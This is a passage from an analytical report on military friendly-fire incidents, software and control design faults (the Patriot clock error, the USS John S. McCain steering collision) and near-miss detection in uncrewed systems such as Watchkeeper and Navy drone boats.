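### One captain and a fault across the fleet

The investigators placed most of the blame on Hodges. They concluded that his decision to fire was wrong given the "totality of information available" to him, that he had poor awareness of the situation, and that his team could not help him regain it. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him.

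On the day of the release, a Navy officer told reporters that the software problem affecting IFF "was not just a cruiser issue. That was across the board." More than 30 Navy surface ships had taken part in the fighting.

These two positions are compatible. If many ships had the fault and only one shot down a friendly jet, the fault alone was not enough to cause a shootdown. But other crews may have come close without anyone recording a near miss. The Navy could search the recordings from those ships for friendly aircraft that the system had marked "unknown". If this happened often and other crews resolved it safely, the case against the Gettysburg's watch team would be stronger. If it happened rarely, other captains may never have faced the same situation.

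The phrase "totality of information available" also calls for some caution, because information can be on the ship without reaching the person who decides, as with the altitude readings on the Vincennes. A report stuck in a computer was not available for Hodges to use.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the investigation, accepted part of the responsibility. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up from the strike group's equipment problems and limited proficiency. Each weakness may have seemed tolerable on its own, and the ship's crew could not easily see them all.

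A senior Navy officer said the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives under the centre that develops tactics for its surface ships. The investigating admiral recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

These figures show effort, but not whether a watch team would now notice a failed IFF display. Independent testing gives some reason for doubt. The Pentagon's testers did not evaluate CEC on Aegis ships in the 2024 fiscal year and had too little data to judge how well it worked there. In March 2025, tracking exercises aboard the Chosin, a cruiser of the same class as the Gettysburg, revealed performance problems in both Aegis and CEC, according to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*. Those tests cannot establish what went wrong on the Gettysburg, and the Navy may have made further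 repairs since. A test that deliberately disables IFF during a change of watch would be stronger evidence than the amount spent.

The Navy has disclosed little about discipline. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times reports that he finished a standard two-year tour. Both may be accurate, because naval officers also use "relieve" for an ordinary handover. According to the Washington Examiner, an official said that measures after the Truman group's accidents ranged from withdrawing a sailor's watch qualification to proceedings under military law, but he declined to publish the results.

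This secrecy caused problems even before the report came out. Accounts by the crew of the lost jet, shared within their squadron, appeared on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be correcting the problem or taking responsibility.

### What the second jet added

The public heard about the near miss much later than the shootdown. The Navy first mentioned one jet, and an unnamed source told Fox News about the second, according to The Maritime Executive. In January 2025 the Navy's vice chief said that the ship had fired on "F/A-18s", in the plural (Breaking Defense, 2025). The public learned about the third jet only from the investigation.

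Accounts of how close the missile came also differ. The second jet's crew estimated one to two plane lengths, The Aviationist gives 100 feet, and Business Insider writes of "just a few feet". A Super Hornet is about 60 feet long, so the crew's estimate amounts to roughly 60 to 120 feet, which is consistent with The Aviationist's figure. Business Insider's phrase is probably loose wording. The crew's estimate is also rough, since they were judging the distance of a fast missile at night from a shaking aircraft.

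The reason the missile missed is less clear. The pilot had switched on the afterburners to outrun it, and the crew saw its motor burn out before it passed behind them. A missile can still coast to its target after burnout, so the burnout alone does not explain the miss. The Washington Times reports that the missile "deactivated before impact", without saying whether somebody on the ship had ordered this. If somebody had, a barrier worked, but if the missile failed or the pilot outran it, nothing on the ship protected the jet.

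The Navy would have learned most of what it did from the first jet alone: the faulty IFF, the uninformed watch team and the lack of joint training. If the Gettysburg had fired at only one aircraft, investigators might also have suspected a broken transponder, as on the Tornado. The second jet made that explanation much less likely, because two jets are unlikely to develop unrelated transponder faults on the same night, and the third jet made it less likely still. The common cause was almost certainly on the ship or in the way the group was operating.

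The second jet also landed with its equipment intact, so engineers could check whether its transponder answered queries and whether its Link 16 terminal was transmitting. Eyer mentions a report that the first jet, which went into the sea, was not transmitting on Link 16 when the ship fired, and these checks would help to test it.

Only survivors could provide some of the evidence. The first crew saw the missile rise and assumed the ship was shooting at a Houthi drone, until the missile turned towards them. Both survived the accident, so the Navy would have had their account even without a near miss. The second crew could describe the whole encounter, including the pilot's decision to hold off ejecting for "one more second". Investigators found that ejecting would have been justified. If the crew had ejected, the Navy would probably have lost the jet even though the missile missed it, and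 the event would have been an accident rather than a near miss.

The third jet is the least explained part of the night, as the published accounts do not explain why the Gettysburg tracked it without firing. Someone may have recognised the jet, the warnings may finally have reached the crew, or the jet may have landed before the crew could fire. Knowing the reason would show whether any barrier worked that night, and other ships could use that information.

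### The Hessen and the drone

Ten months earlier, in February 2024, the German frigate Hessen had a near miss in the same waters with an American Reaper drone that it had failed to identify as friendly. As far as the public record shows, the cause was simpler, because the drone was not transmitting an identification signal and asking nearby allies did not settle whose it was.

Germany does not appear to have published an investigation comparable to the US Navy's, so it is unclear which allies the Hessen asked, how long it waited and whether the drone's operators ever received the question. An ally may answer "not ours" in good faith if another command runs the drone and has not told anyone. A shared list of drone flights, or a duty officer who could check with every command in the area, might have helped. Better IFF equipment on the Hessen would not have helped, because the drone was not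 transmitting.

Early German press reports attributed the miss to a technical defect. Business Insider later reported that the ship's radar had malfunctioned. The two explanations are compatible, because a ship's radar normally helps guide such missiles to their targets.

A hit would have revealed the identification failure just as clearly, and probably sooner, because the Americans would have gone looking for a missing drone. But it would have concealed the defect that made the missiles miss. The same defect could have left the frigate unable to stop a real attack.

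Because the drone survived, engineers could examine its equipment and settings to establish whether its transponder had failed or somebody had switched it off. A wreck on the seabed might not have shown this. The near miss saved no additional witnesses, since the drone had no crew on board and its remote operators would have been safe either way. A fault in the transponder would call for a repair, while a deliberate choice to switch it off would call for better coordination.

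### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely, but the loss of the aircraft makes this an accident rather than a near miss. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake.

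That phrase could refer to fighters as well as missile batteries on the ground, and Air Data News notes that the command had not specified whether the missiles came from the ground or the air. Within two days, sources familiar with the initial findings were blaming a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Later reports describe a single fighter that fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes this as a shift away from ground-based defences as the main explanation.

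The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* says an attack by another aircraft could plausibly explain how all the crews survived. This is some evidence that the fighter was responsible, but the main evidence is still unnamed people's descriptions of early assessments. Neither government appears to have published final findings.

Some commentators drew conclusions before the evidence supported them. New Lines Magazine ran an essay whose title linked the shootdown to the dangers of AI systems, although the essay acknowledged that the cause might not be known soon. If a pilot chose the targets and fired, the comparison with Patriot in 2003 fits much less well than it did when people pictured a missile battery. Anyone who had entered the event in a database as a failure of automated air defence would have had to correct the entry within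 days, and people who had read the first version might never have seen the correction.

Identification may still have been part of the problem. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former pilot told the magazine that a missing IFF signal would not have justified an attack without some sign of hostile intent. That rule is much stricter than the one Eyer describes for ships under attack.

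The newer reports don't rule out a role for automation either. A data link or a ground controller's computer could have marked the F-15Es as hostile before the Kuwaiti pilot fired. To find out, investigators would need the fighter's recordings, the controllers' radio traffic and the pilot's account of what he thought he was shooting at.

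## Faults in software and controls

Navy investigators blamed the Gettysburg's captain for most of what went wrong in December 2024, although other ships had the same software problem with identification friend or foe (IFF). A design can make a mistake easy to commit or hard to notice, so investigators who find that an operator erred still have to determine how much the equipment contributed.

### From operator error to design fault

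Suppose a sailor means to hand over control of only a ship's engines but hands over the steering as well. The investigator begins by repeating the sailor's actions on the same version of the equipment, with the same settings, to see what each button did and what the screen showed. If the screen hardly changed, the sailor had little chance of noticing the mistake.

The investigator then gives other crews the same task without telling them what went wrong. If six of 20 crews also hand over the steering, replacing the sailor would achieve little. If none do, the sailor may have been unusually careless, but an error that one crew in ten would make has about a 12 per cent chance of not appearing among 20 crews. The choice of crews also matters, because a manufacturer's own staff may easily avoid a mistake that a sailor in his first months at sea would make.

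The investigator next examines the requirement behind the feature. Somebody usually had a reason for allowing the steering to move between consoles. If that reason still holds, engineers have to keep the function and make the mistake harder to make. If it depended on an assumption about how crews would use the equipment, the investigator has to check whether they still use it that way.

The last step is to search the rest of the fleet for the same condition, such as the same software version or the same missing page in a manual. Where consoles record commands, the search may also find near misses. For example, if steering moved to the wrong console in open water and moved back ten seconds later, the transfer would have caused no damage and probably gone unreported.

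### The Patriot clock error

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot battery covering the area, never fired. Its failure to fire was an accident in the ordinary sense. The battery's own software caused it, and there had been a precursor two weeks earlier. Under an exclusion like the Navy's, however, the deaths would count as combat losses because the Scud was an enemy weapon.

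GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how the software failed. When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where it would be next and processed only the signals from a small area around that point, called the range gate. If an object appeared there, the computer treated it as a confirmed Scud. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time would put the gate in the wrong place.

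Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since the last restart and stored the count as a whole number. After an hour the count was 36,000. To use it in a prediction, the computer had to convert it into seconds, in effect by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. It begins 0.000110011001100 and continues for ever. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the number short. GAO's figures match a cut after 23 binary places, which turns one tenth into

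209,715 ÷ 2,097,152 = 0.0999999046

Each tick of the clock was therefore too short by about 0.0000000954 seconds. One hundred hours contain 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks, and

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time. The first three columns below come from GAO. The last column is extrapolated from a measurement made at eight hours, when the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent.

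| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

When the gate has shifted by half its width, a missile that should be in the middle is at the edge. Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud beyond that point. Alpha Battery would have reached that shift after about 20 hours. It had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate was off by about two and a half times its width.

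The distances in the table imply a Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which would still put the Scud far outside the gate.

GAO's explanation is incomplete. The computer needs only the time since the last detection to predict the next position. If it had converted both clock readings the same way, their errors would almost have cancelled out, however long the system had been running. The shift could grow with running time only if part of the software handled time differently from the rest. An engineer fixing the fault would therefore need to make the conversions consistent as well as more precise.

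GAO's staff checked the Army's diagnosis by reading the programs and machine instructions involved, and repeated the key calculations to check the repair. They could not replay the event because Alpha Battery had recorded nothing. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders had decided against attaching portable ones because they feared these might shut the system down. According to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), Army investigators considered the software the most likely cause but thought nobody would ever know for certain. The battalion's commander watched the Scud approach on a monitor in his bunker and saw that Alpha Battery's radar was not tracking it. Because other equipment had detected the missile, this is consistent with a fault in the battery's own processing.

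### Why the warning did not help

Israeli commanders did attach recorders to their Patriots. On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing the 20 per cent shift after eight hours. The shift was a precursor rather than a near miss, since nothing in GAO's account suggests that it had caused an Israeli battery to lose a Scud. The office confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February.

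The Army could have worked out a safe limit from the Israeli figure. A shift of 20 per cent in eight hours is 2.5 per cent an hour, or 50 per cent after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials never did this calculation. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews ran the system for less than eight hours at a time. The Army had originally wanted Patriot for Europe, where batteries would move often to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War the batteries stayed in place to guard airfields and cities.

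On 21 February the office sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. The message did not define "very long", so a crew whose system had been on for a day and a half could reasonably have concluded that it did not apply to them. Alpha Battery's run of more than 100 hours must have begun by 21 February, so a clear instruction sent that day could have reached the crew before the error became dangerous.

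A one-sentence instruction could have told batteries to restart the system at least every eight hours until the new software arrived. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Three restarts a day would have put a battery out of action for less than five minutes in total, whereas installing new software took at least an hour. Commanders worried about a Scud arriving during a restart could have chosen when to do it and had neighbouring batteries take turns.

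The Seattle Times reported, from Army documents released to the Associated Press, that crews usually shut the computer off briefly after several hours. This cleared the clock error, which the crews did not know existed, and so helped to conceal it. The program office gave the software change no particular significance because "no prior related tracking problems had been seen". The lack of observed problems was poor evidence of safety because US batteries had no recorders to detect them.

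The two accounts differ on whether operators were warned. The newspaper reported that no alert had gone to them, while GAO later described the message of 21 February. The newspaper also reported that the corrected software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, while GAO reported that it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Both dates may be right if the tape spent two days in transit within the country. Army officials told GAO that the delay came from arranging air and ground transport in wartime. The newspaper's opening suggested that operators might have averted the failure by pausing the computer. A pause might have worked, but the suggestion is unfair to the crew because nobody had told them that pausing mattered.

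### Steering the John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors. The helmsman had reported a loss of steering three minutes earlier, but the steering worked throughout. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the crew had moved steering control to another console without realising.

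The Navy had fitted the ship with a touch-screen navigation system a year before. A sailor at the helm could control both steering and speed, or hand one of them to a second sailor at the neighbouring console, the lee helm. Miller, Rose and colleagues of the news organisation ProPublica report that in the normal, computer-assisted mode, both sailors had to press a button before control of the steering transferred. In backup manual mode, they write, a sailor at any other station could take the steering without the helmsman's agreement. The purpose was to let sailors elsewhere take over the ship at once if an attack destroyed the bridge.

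At about 4:35 that morning, the system produced another in a long series of false alarms. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted its automated functions and ordered a switch to backup manual mode. Some 45 minutes later he noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time, so he ordered the sailor at the lee helm to take over the speed. During the transfer, control of the steering also moved to the lee helm. Each screen showed which station had control, but in a small box with text little bigger than that of a typed letter, and neither sailor noticed the change.

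The ship began to drift left because nobody was correcting its course. The transfer had also unlinked the two propeller shafts. When an officer ordered a lower speed, the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left shaft, and the right one turned the ship further left.

| Control | What it did | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Moved to the lee helm | It had failed |
| Speed | Slowed the left shaft only | It slowed both shafts |
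| Red emergency button | Took control for the station where someone pressed it | It sent control to the station at the stern |

According to NTSB findings reprinted by PassageMaker, pressing the red button at the helm when the steering seemed to fail would probably have prevented the collision. The helmsman thought the button would send control to the stern. Paradies (2019), writing for a company that sells accident-investigation methods, says the officer in charge of the watch skipped that step because she thought it would only put the steering in manual mode, where it already was. Later, sailors at the stern took control by pressing their own button, but someone on the bridge, trying to help, pressed the one there and took control back.

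Nobody has established who transferred the steering. The three sailors at the consoles denied doing so. The Navy's investigators and the NTSB relied on the system's logs, which showed no malfunction, and concluded that someone must have made the transfer by mistake, most likely at the lee helm. An unnoticed tap is conceivable, since technicians had sometimes disabled the touch screens because accidental taps moved the rudder. But a single stray tap is a less likely explanation because taking the steering required choosing from a menu.

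### Where the investigators and the Navy put the blame

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists the bridge team's confusion, the team's failure to follow the emergency procedure, and the use of backup manual mode as contributing factors. The NTSB also found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely, but did not include the design in the formal statement of cause.

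The Navy's response focused on the crew and their commanders. It charged Sanchez with homicide, then dropped that charge and accepted his guilty plea to dereliction of duty. The chief petty officer responsible for training the helmsmen pleaded guilty to the same offence, although he had received at most an hour's instruction himself. The Navy also removed five senior commanders, including four admirals. Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone who had developed or introduced the system. A Navy spokesman told them there was no single cause and cited human error compounded by complacency and overconfidence.

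The Navy's review found that the system had "known vulnerabilities" when crews shifted control of steering and thrust, and that nobody had explained them clearly to operators. The Navy then ordered every destroyer captain using the system to give steering and speed to separate sailors, as Sanchez had done. The NTSB later found that making this change close to other ships had increased the risk of an accident. The Navy's order is compatible with that finding if captains make the change early. The NTSB also recommended staying in computer-assisted mode except in an emergency.

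A court can decide whether Sanchez neglected his duty without finding out why the mistake was so easy to make. What other sailors believed and did is useful evidence of why. Many of the McCain's crew misunderstood the red button in the same way, so one helmsman's carelessness is a poor explanation. Two other captains had also told Sanchez that the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. A simulator trial with crews from other destroyers would have been stronger evidence, but none appears in the published accounts.

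ProPublica later built a three-dimensional model of the two consoles from manuals, photographs and interviews. ProPublica found that the Navy's manual did not fully explain how to split the controls in backup mode and did not mention the button that linked the propeller shafts. The model shows how little the screens changed when control moved between consoles, but viewers cannot use it to judge how many crews would have noticed, because they already know what to look for.

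### Earlier trouble with the same controls

The first destroyer with the new system sailed in 2011. In 2014 the Navy discovered that one component malfunctioned when it tracked more than 150 ships, and told sailors to delete some before the count reached that number. On the McCain the system began crashing soon after installation. Technicians who came aboard in January 2017 could not reproduce the error but told Sanchez that the potential for such failures was "inherent". By March his engineers were calling the system "unstable". In August alone it raised 63 alerts, most of them about steering. The ship was on its way to have programmers examine the system when it collided with the tanker.

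None of these reports concerned steering that had moved to the wrong console, as far as Miller and colleagues describe them. They still count as precursors because the false alarms made Sanchez distrust the automation, which led him to switch off a barrier, the requirement that two people confirm a transfer. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, had trusted its machine too much. The false steering alarms also made it easier for everyone on the bridge to believe that the steering had really failed.

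Few of these problems reached anyone who could have connected them. A Navy official told the reporters that a Navy database of faults in major ship systems contained no report mentioning the navigation system until 2018. The McCain's second in command said that the crew usually responded to a fault by restarting the system. Restarting cleared the alarm but left no record for analysts ashore. Because of staff shortages, the Navy had also waived the requirement to have a specially trained technician on board.

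The Navy has since begun fitting physical throttles and simpler screens. It expected the programme to take seven years and include 32 existing destroyers. The Naval Safety Command has also circulated lessons on real and perceived steering failures. The older consoles' logs recorded who had control, so the Navy could search them for brief, unintended transfers of control.

### Ding's case against the way armed forces buy software

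Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that accidents like these begin years earlier, when armed forces order and develop software. He blames the "waterfall" model, in which a contractor completes the requirements, design, programming and testing in sequence, and users see the system only near the end. In his account, involving users so late leads to confusing displays, leaves weaknesses they could have pointed out, and means that by the time testers find a problem, the design is too expensive to change. He recommends developing software in short cycles, with users trying each version.

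For one of his four cases, the shooting down of an airliner by the Vincennes, Ding interviewed Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Jaffe had served on ships with similar systems in Vietnam and fought for a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA at a single meeting of a few hours. Jaffe was speaking decades later, and Ding writes in his notes that RCA's managers had some good objections, including limited screen space and a radar beam too wide to measure rates of climb reliably. A GAO audit of Aegis testing is less open to hindsight because its staff finished their interviews before the airliner was shot down. By then they had found that crews could guess the direction and timing of test attacks.

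For the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Ding relies largely on Hawley, who told him that one early control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. On the McCain collision, Ding reports that the Navy had not consulted its own human factors specialists. After the collision, the Navy surveyed crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens.

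His fourth case is a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with a program that its own software unit, Kessel Run, had developed in short cycles. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the unit fixed it within 12 hours with help from the program's users.

Other researchers usually explain such accidents by the complexity of the technology, an approach called normal accident theory, or by the culture of the organisation operating it. Ding accepts that both matter but objects that these researchers mostly examine what armed forces do after a system enters service, and so overlook the contractors. He notes that the Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the contractor RCA.

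| Explanation | What fits at Dhahran | What fits on the McCain |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Little, because the drift was predictable | Steering and two shafts could be split among several stations |
| Organisational culture | No recorders, no calculated limit, a vague message | An hour's training at most for the trainer; alarms cleared by restarting |
| Software development | The software suited runs of a few hours | Touch screens the crews disliked; no advice from the Navy's own specialists |

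Ding uses Dhahran to illustrate his theory when he introduces it, though it is not one of his four cases. He argues that a better culture in the Army could not have prevented the failure, which he attributes to a disconnect between soldiers and the contractors who wrote the software. GAO's chronology supports only part of this. The people maintaining the software did misunderstand how crews used it, but they worked in the Army's own project office. They were also not slow. They released a correction five days after receiving the Israeli data and modified the software six times during the conflict. The Army failed to calculate a limit on running time and pass it on, which an organisation that took small anomalies seriously might well have done. Asking users earlier might not have helped, because crews training for a mobile war in Europe had no reason to ask for a clock that stayed accurate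 for 100 hours.

His argument is stronger for the McCain, where ordinary users could have pointed out the tiny label and the confusing button in an afternoon. Even so, destroyers had sailed with the system for years without a major accident, and a safer mode was available. Ralph Soule, who writes about highly reliable organisations, notes that the ship's qualification standard did not require sailors to show they could transfer control between stations. This suggests that better training could have prevented the collision even with the flawed consoles.

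The McCain collision also points to a problem with Ding's remedy. Northrop Grumman, the contractor, kept improving the system after the first ships received it, so the controls differed between destroyers. The McCain's manual was three years out of date. Frequent revision can therefore create new errors unless the manuals and training change with each version.

Ding examines three systems that had accidents and one that performed well, which limits what he can show. The waterfall model was the usual way to develop military software, so it also produced many systems that never had a serious accident. In the early 1990s, GAO described poorly defined requirements as a recurring problem across defence software. Showing that the waterfall model raises the risk of accidents would require comparing accident rates for similar systems developed in different ways. The Kabul case doesn't allow that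 comparison, because it was a single operation in which a software failure might have stranded an aircraft without fuel but could not have fired a missile. Ding himself doubts that continuous revision would suit the command and control of nuclear weapons.

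## Near misses in uncrewed and learning systems

After the McCain's collision, sailors could tell investigators what they had thought each button did. An uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard to give such an account or to notice a near miss, and its operator may be many miles away or watching several vehicles at once. If a drone boat passes two metres from a buoy at night, the only trace may be a few lines of position data that nobody has a reason to read. To find such events, a service has to decide in advance what a near miss looks like in the data and then search for it.

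### Searching the data

An analyst can search with several measures, each of which has a blind spot.

| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum separation | The shortest distance between two vehicles, or a vehicle and an obstacle, during an encounter | A fast approach that ended in a late, violent turn some way off |
| Time to collision | The time until two objects meet if neither changes speed or course | Two vehicles travelling side by side, dangerously close |
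| Area breach | Any time spent outside the area where the vehicle has permission to operate | A breach that a navigation error conceals |
| Operator takeover | A person takes control from the automation | Dangers that the operator never noticed |
| Sensor disagreement | Two sensors differ about the same quantity by more than a set tolerance | A fault that affects both sensors alike |

The simplest formula for time to collision is

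distance ÷ closing speed

Suppose one drone boat has stalled and another is heading straight for it at 15 metres per second (about 29 knots). At a distance of 150 metres, the time to collision is 10 seconds. If a remote operator takes four seconds to react and the moving boat needs another six to turn away, the operator has no time to spare.

The formula can also raise a false alarm. If the moving boat's course will take it 20 metres to one side of the stalled one, the distance and closing speed at that range are almost the same as before, so the result is still about ten seconds. Analysts therefore also calculate the closest approach. If *r* is the moving boat's position relative to the stalled one and *v* is its relative velocity, then

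time to closest approach = −(*r* · *v*) ÷ |*v*|²

Here *r* is (150, 20) metres and *v* is (−15, 0) metres per second. Multiplying the matching components and adding the products gives −2,250, and the square of the speed is 225. The closest approach therefore comes after 10 seconds, when the boats are 20 metres apart. Whether that is a near miss depends on the size of the boats, the waves and the accuracy of the positions. If each recorded position could be wrong by ten metres, the boats may have come close to touching.

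Operator takeovers are harder to interpret than separation distances, because operators often take control for routine reasons such as docking. To check whether a takeover prevented a collision, an analyst can rerun the recorded scene in a simulator with the takeover removed. If the simulated vehicle hits something, the original event was probably a near miss.

Most of these measures require someone to choose a threshold. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 encounters between boats, and a careful review of all of them would find 20 near misses. Flagging every encounter below a certain time to collision might give the following results.

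| Threshold | Near misses flagged | Near misses overlooked | Harmless encounters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 seconds | 18 | 2 | 90 |
| 20 seconds | 20 | 0 | 400 |

At 20 seconds the search finds every near miss, but only one flag in 21 is a near miss. If each flag takes 15 minutes to review, the analysts need 105 hours to find 20 events. That may be worthwhile for armed boats but excessive for small survey craft. A warning that interrupts an operator needs a much stricter threshold, since an operator who got 400 false alarms would soon learn to ignore it. The thresholds for review and for warnings can differ, and the loss of a British drone shows what can happen when there is only a threshold for warnings.

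### Twenty-five flights without a backup

Watchkeeper is an uncrewed surveillance aircraft that the British Army bought from Thales. On 24 March 2017, Watchkeeper WK043 crashed into Cardigan Bay during a training flight from West Wales Airport. Nobody was hurt, but the loss of the aircraft makes the crash an accident. The Defence Safety Authority's inquiry report, *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019), found that the aircraft had taken off without a usable backup computer.

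The flight computer had two identical halves, Side A and Side B. Side B was supposed to copy Side A's mode during the flight and take over if Side A failed. Side B received its commands over two data links, and the pre-flight test had a fault code for each. It still worked normally with one link down, but with both down it could not receive the take-off command and stayed in standby, the mode for an aircraft on the ground.

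Both codes appeared that morning. The test operator read them over the radio, an instructor said they were normal, and the aircraft took off. Nineteen minutes later Side A failed, most likely because of a fuse or capacitor. The monitor that chose which side was in control checked only that Side B was running, not its mode, so it gave control to a computer set to keep the engine idle and the control surfaces neutral. A third backup could have tried to hold the aircraft level, but it would have started only if both sides had stopped.

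The inquiry had full data for 80 flights from the airfield since the start of 2015, and Side B had stayed in standby on 25 of them. The earlier flights were precursors rather than near misses, because Side A kept working and the aircraft were never about to crash. A search for close approaches or area breaches would have missed them. But both sides recorded their modes, so a simple comparison after landing would have revealed the problem on the first such flight.

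People had known about the codes since 2013. In 2014 a reply to a fault report advised that either code was acceptable, but it did not cover whether both could safely be ignored together. A published procedure required technicians to replace parts if the codes persisted, but airfield staff were surprised when the inquiry found it. Thales closed the problem in December 2015 after changing the test software and seeing no recurrence in trials. Flights with both codes resumed in August 2016. On the day of the accident, the test operator thought the crew had a list of acceptable codes, while the crew thought these two were acceptable, so nobody had decided to accept the risk.

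The crew had been looking at a different problem. They received 21 warnings in nine minutes, many of them about the engine, whose recorded speed was jumping between zero and more than 11,000 revolutions per minute within milliseconds, which no engine can do. On an earlier flight the two sides had also recorded different numbers of jumps, further evidence that the fault was in the measurements and not the engine.

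WK043 had shown such jumps on 27 of its 32 flights, and they grew worse over time. The crew's display warned only above 9,000 or below 2,000 revolutions, and most of the jumps stayed between those limits, so nobody investigated. The Defence Safety Authority recommended routine analysis after each flight for anomalies too small to trigger a warning. The recommendation is sensible because a more sensitive warning would have exposed a real fault, although it probably wouldn't have saved the aircraft, since the Authority found no link between the jumps and the crash.

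The inquiry concluded that the crew could have done nothing in flight to prevent the accident. Its twelve contributory factors include the hardware failure and the monitor's design, but most concern poor documentation, training and reporting. Lieutenant General Felton, who headed the authority, thought the earlier Watchkeeper losses showed the same incomplete understanding of the system. The crew's emergency reference cards filled 265 pages, compared with 80 for the Army's Wildcat helicopter.

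Three Watchkeepers had already crashed. WK031 and WK006 crashed on landing after their crews used an override without understanding its effects. In WK042, ice in the airspeed probe disrupted the flight controls until the aircraft stalled, Janes reported. In June 2018, WK050 landed too far along the runway and hit a tree near a school, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*. It was the fifth loss from a fleet of 54.

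### Drone boats off California

The US Navy had two failures with drone boats in the summer of 2025. In one, on 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical treatment. The Navy's preliminary finding was that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. A spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had caused it.

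In July a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and landed in the water, Reuters reported. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat striking a wave and riding up just before the impact. The boats came from competing companies, BlackSea and Saronic.

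One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both events came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon unit that had bought technology for the tests then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. The pause does not show that L3Harris's product was at fault, and the company said it stood behind the product's safety.

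| Event | Near miss or accident | Faults that investigators or sources identified |
|---|---|---|
| WK031, October 2014 | Accident | People and documents: an override whose effects the crew did not know |
| WK006, November 2015 | Accident | People and documents: the same override, and messages the crew did not understand |
| WK042, February 2017 | Accident | Ice in the airspeed probe; poor understanding of how the software rejected sensor readings |
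| WK043, March 2017 | Accident | Hardware, two missing data links, the monitor's design, and staff who accepted the codes |
| Capsizing, June 2025 | Near miss for the captain; an accident if the support boat was badly damaged | Software, communication between systems, and people, according to one unnamed source |
| Boat collision, July 2025 | Accident, assuming serious damage | The same source gave the same combination |

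An "inadvertent command" could mean that someone pressed the wrong button, that the autonomy software sent the command, or that the vessel's controller misread a harmless message. Each needs a different repair, and investigators could tell them apart using a log of every command's sender and content. Physically disconnecting the engine before towing would help in all three cases. For the July collision, investigators would first need to know whether the moving boat had detected the stalled one. If it had, the fault was probably in its planning or steering.

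### A method for human–machine failures

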